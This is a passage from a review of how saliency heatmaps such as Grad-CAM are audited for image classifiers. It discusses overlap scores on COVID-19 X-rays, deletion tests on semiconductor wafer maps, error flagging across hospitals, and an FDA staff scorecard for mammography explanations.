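The audit shows that a doctor should not treat a Grad-CAM map as an outline of disease. It doesn't show that Grad-CAM misrepresents the network. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that the error could come from either the network or the attribution method. A later paper, *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, summarises the result less carefully, as seven methods giving "significantly different explanations" from the human benchmark. The radiologists were locating disease, not explaining a network. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) applies the benchmark's software and both of its scores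 to a network designed to explain its own predictions.

### Overlap with the lungs

In *Beyond Black-Box AI*, Saeed and Rashid (2026) used overlap to rank networks. They took six networks trained on ordinary photographs, froze the convolutional layers, and trained a new final layer to detect COVID-19. Of the 1,300 chest X-rays they used, 613 were from patients with the disease and 687 were from people with healthy lungs. For the 195 test images, they kept the parts of each Grad-CAM map with a value of at least 0.5 and compared them with outlines of the lungs.

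| Network | Accuracy | Mean IoU | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 95.90% | 0.4015 | 0.5682 |
| NASNet-Large | 94.87% | 0.3053 | 0.4635 |
| VGG19 | 94.87% | 0.0007 | 0.0014 |
| ResNet-101 | 94.36% | 0.2063 | 0.3389 |
| NASNet-Mobile | 93.33% | 0.3032 | 0.4597 |
| VGG16 | 90.77% | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |

Saeed and Rashid conclude that VGG19 relied on image artefacts rather than the lungs, and that Xception is the most promising of the six networks for clinical use. They also recommend making IoU and Dice standard in any assessment of interpretability.

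The outlines cover the whole of both lungs, healthy or diseased, so even a perfect score would show only that the heatmap marked the lungs. About half of the test images show healthy lungs, with no disease to highlight. A heatmap that marks only diseased tissue can also get a low IoU. If COVID-19 affected a tenth of the lung area and the heatmap marked exactly that tenth, the IoU would be 0.10, half of ResNet-101's average.

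The ranking also lacks a baseline. A heatmap that covered the entire image would have an IoU equal to the lungs' share of the image. If that share were 30%, this uninformative heatmap would score the same as both NASNet networks and higher than ResNet-101. Saeed and Rashid observed that heatmaps from Xception and the two NASNet networks were consistently concentrated near the centre of the image, so a fixed central blob might also have scored well.

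VGG19's result looks more decisive because its heat often lay in the corners and along the borders, but a fixed threshold can exaggerate such a pattern. If one corner cell had a value of 1 and 40 cells over the lungs each had 0.4, only the corner would survive the threshold. The IoU would be 0, although 94% of the heat would be on the lungs. The single output is also a problem because it rises for COVID-19 and falls for healthy lungs. Unless the tester reverses its sign, a Grad-CAM map of a healthy X-ray shows only the evidence against the correct answer.

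The hot corners in the heatmaps are still a good reason for suspicion, since X-rays often have printed markers there. Saeed and Rashid didn't run a removal test, which could have checked this directly by covering the corners and then the lungs and comparing the changes in the output. The table also doesn't show much conflict between accuracy and overlap. Xception ranks first on both, and its accuracy lead over VGG19 is two images out of 195.

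A thesis on the same experiment, *Interpretable Quantitation Analysis of CNN Models Based on GRAD-CAM for Covid-19 Classification*, also reports that a reduced version of Xception was as accurate as the full model, but its heatmaps overlapped less with the lungs. The smaller network may have learned to use other evidence, or the change in architecture may have changed the map Grad-CAM produced.

### Heat on the chest when the network is wrong

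*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* tested whether heat on the right anatomy is more common when the network is right, as it should be if such heat indicated reliance on disease. The score was equivalent to the lift described earlier, with the chest as the reference region, so a uniform heatmap would score 1. For a DenseNet-121, fewer than 3% of positive findings scored below 1, but between 47% and 64% of the positive findings were wrong, depending on the site.

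The table shows how well two measures separated the network's correct findings from its false alarms. Each number is the probability that a randomly chosen correct finding scores higher than a randomly chosen false alarm, so 0.5 is chance. Confidence here is how far the network's output was above its threshold for reporting a finding.

| Site | Heat on the chest | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
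| Training hospital, USA | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford, USA | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Two hospitals in Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

At the training hospital, after adjusting for confidence, heatmaps concentrated on the chest were slightly more common for false alarms than for correct detections. An error detector fitted there therefore treated such heatmaps as a sign of error. In Hanoi they were a sign of a correct detection, so including the heatmap score made the detector worse. Differences in the mix of diseases probably caused much of this reversal. Within a single type of finding, the heatmap score was close to chance at separating false alarms from correct detections at both sites.

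According to the audit, the weak results arise because the network raises a confident false alarm when it detects what it treats as strong evidence of disease in the chest, just as it does when it is right. A faithful heatmap would highlight the chest in both cases, so the results aren't evidence against Grad-CAM's fidelity, but they are a reason not to use a sensible-looking heatmap to reassure a doctor about an individual patient.

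Only an audit across real hospitals could have revealed the reversal. The same data also showed a more serious fault unrelated to heatmaps. With thresholds chosen at the training hospital, the DenseNet-121 detected 42% of edema cases there but fewer than 1% at Stanford, even though it ranked the Stanford X-rays fairly well. Real data can also be mislabeled. The training hospital's labels came from software that read radiology reports, so some of the network's "false alarms" there were probably real findings that the software had missed.

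### A heatmap that hardly changed

Factories use similar networks to sort defective products. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) studied maps of semiconductor wafers, in which each pixel records whether a chip passed or failed. The networks had to recognise nine patterns, including a cluster of failures in the centre, a ring around the edge and no defect.

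A ResNet-18 with added attention modules and a DenseNet-121 both had a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of about 90%. But the ResNet's Grad-CAM maps highlighted nearly the same area in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. The DenseNet's maps also varied little between wafers, but they highlighted a different corner. For one wafer with a cluster of failures in the centre, the DenseNet's Grad-CAM map highlighted the lower left, while an occlusion map of the same network highlighted the centre.

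One example could be a fluke, so the deletion tests are more important. Jia and colleagues compared each heatmap with a random order of pixels and with the random-masking method RISE. They also included a small vision transformer, which they explained with Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights across layers. The table gives deletion areas, where lower is better.

| Network and usual method | Random order, zeros | Usual method, zeros | RISE, zeros | Usual method, blur |
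|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.498 | 0.486 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.508 | 0.544 | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.480 | 0.221 | 0.093 | 0.693 |

Grad-CAM did no better than a random order on either convolutional network. RISE did far better, so the networks depended on particular pixels that Grad-CAM failed to find. This comparison resolves the ambiguity in the X-ray audits, where either the network or the heatmap could have caused a poor score. The size of RISE's lead is less certain, because RISE makes its heatmap by covering pixels with zeros and the test removes pixels in the same way.

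Jia and colleagues attribute Grad-CAM's failure on wafer maps partly to its indirect use of gradients and partly to its coarse grid, but the grid may matter more than they suggest. A standard ResNet-18 shrinks an image 32-fold in each direction, so a wafer map 64 pixels wide would end up as a grid of 2 by 2 cells. Each cell would cover a quarter of the wafer and draw on information from well beyond that quarter. Even knowing exactly how each cell contributed to the class score would reveal almost nothing about where a defect is. The failure on wafers is therefore weak evidence about how Grad-CAM performs on larger images.

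The choice of replacement value also changed the ranking of the networks. With zeros, the transformer had by far the best deletion area, but with blur it had the worst of the three. Whether Grad-CAM beat a random order on Poolpol and colleagues' breast scans also depended on the replacement value. Zeros make more sense for wafers than for photographs, because zero is the code for the background. But a hole in the middle of a wafer is unlike anything in the training data, while blurring may leave enough of a defect for the network to recognise.

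Jia and colleagues then repeated the audit on photographs of manufactured objects such as leather, carpet and transistors, in which people had outlined the defects. The transformer's heatmaps had the highest IoU with the defects (0.244) but the worst deletion area (0.770). The ResNet's heatmaps had an IoU of 0.133 but the best deletion area (0.413). This evidence is limited because each network was trained only once, and deletion area depends on a network's confidence as well as its heatmap. Overlap and deletion also diverged in Akter and colleagues' brain-scan experiment.

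RISE was no longer a reliable reference on these photographs. Its deletion area on the DenseNet was 0.938, compared with 0.671 for Grad-CAM. An auditor who checked Grad-CAM only against RISE would have reached opposite conclusions on the two datasets.

Heatmaps that look focused can still score worse than a random baseline. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* showed a network only the parts of chest X-rays that each heatmap ranked highest. Grad-CAM scored 0.594 on this test and a random mask scored 0.683, where higher is better. The paper advises caution with the score, partly because Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused in a visual comparison. A better reason for caution is that scattered pixels may give the network a rough view of the whole image. Disagreement with visual impressions is a poor reason to doubt a fidelity score, because the score is meant to check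 those impressions.

### A scorecard for mammograms

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) propose a scorecard that reports four criteria separately instead of treating one score as a measure of interpretability. All four researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The criteria are consistency (whether the heatmap stays similar after small changes to the image), plausibility, fidelity, and usefulness (whether the heatmap helps a clinician do the task better or faster).

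They tried the first three on Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM, using a network that detects breast lesions. The 150 test mammograms were synthetic, and half contained a lesion whose exact position was known, so there was no doubt about the reference regions. However, synthetic images are unlikely to contain the unexpected shortcuts that audits of real scans can reveal.

The heatmaps from both Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM varied when the radiation dose changed or the image was rotated, even though the network's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation-CAM's heatmaps overlapped much better with the lesions. Ablation-CAM also did better on fidelity. To assess fidelity, Lago and colleagues randomized the network's weights or masked the heatmap's hottest region, then measured how the heatmap and the network's accuracy changed. Masking Ablation-CAM's hottest region lowered accuracy, while masking Eigen-CAM's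 left it largely unchanged.

The drop in accuracy is good evidence that Ablation-CAM found regions the network needed. The change in the heatmap is weaker evidence. In one example, masking the hottest region greatly changed the heatmap but not the prediction, and Lago and colleagues count this as a sign of higher fidelity. In a deletion test, the same result would count against the heatmap, because the network evidently didn't need the region. The comparison was also easy, since Eigen-CAM does not use the class score, and it doesn't show whether the scorecard could separate two good methods.

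A bigger problem is that Lago and colleagues would assess plausibility before fidelity and send clinicians only the heatmaps that pass both tests. They describe a flawed network that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background. A heatmap that revealed this flaw would be faithful but implausible, so their procedure would reject it before anyone measured its fidelity. If fidelity were tested first, such a heatmap could serve as a warning about the network.

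Lago and colleagues define usefulness and suggest testing it by asking clinicians to do a task with and without the heatmap, but they did not run this test in their case study.

### What official guidance asks for

Part of the demand for explanations comes from official and professional bodies. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* notes that international consensus guidance on trustworthy AI in health care lists explainability among its six guiding principles. The American Medical Association also emphasises transparency and explainability, according to Lago and colleagues. These general principles don't establish that any particular overlap or fidelity score is enough to satisfy them.

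The mammography scorecard comes closest to a regulator's view of how to measure these properties, but it is a research proposal by FDA staff and does not set requirements for manufacturers. Lago and colleagues wrote that no comprehensive framework for evaluating AI explanations was available and that they hoped to start a discussion. Their scorecard has no pass marks, and they argue that developers would have to define and justify acceptable values for each application, since some tasks may need high consistency while others depend more on fidelity.
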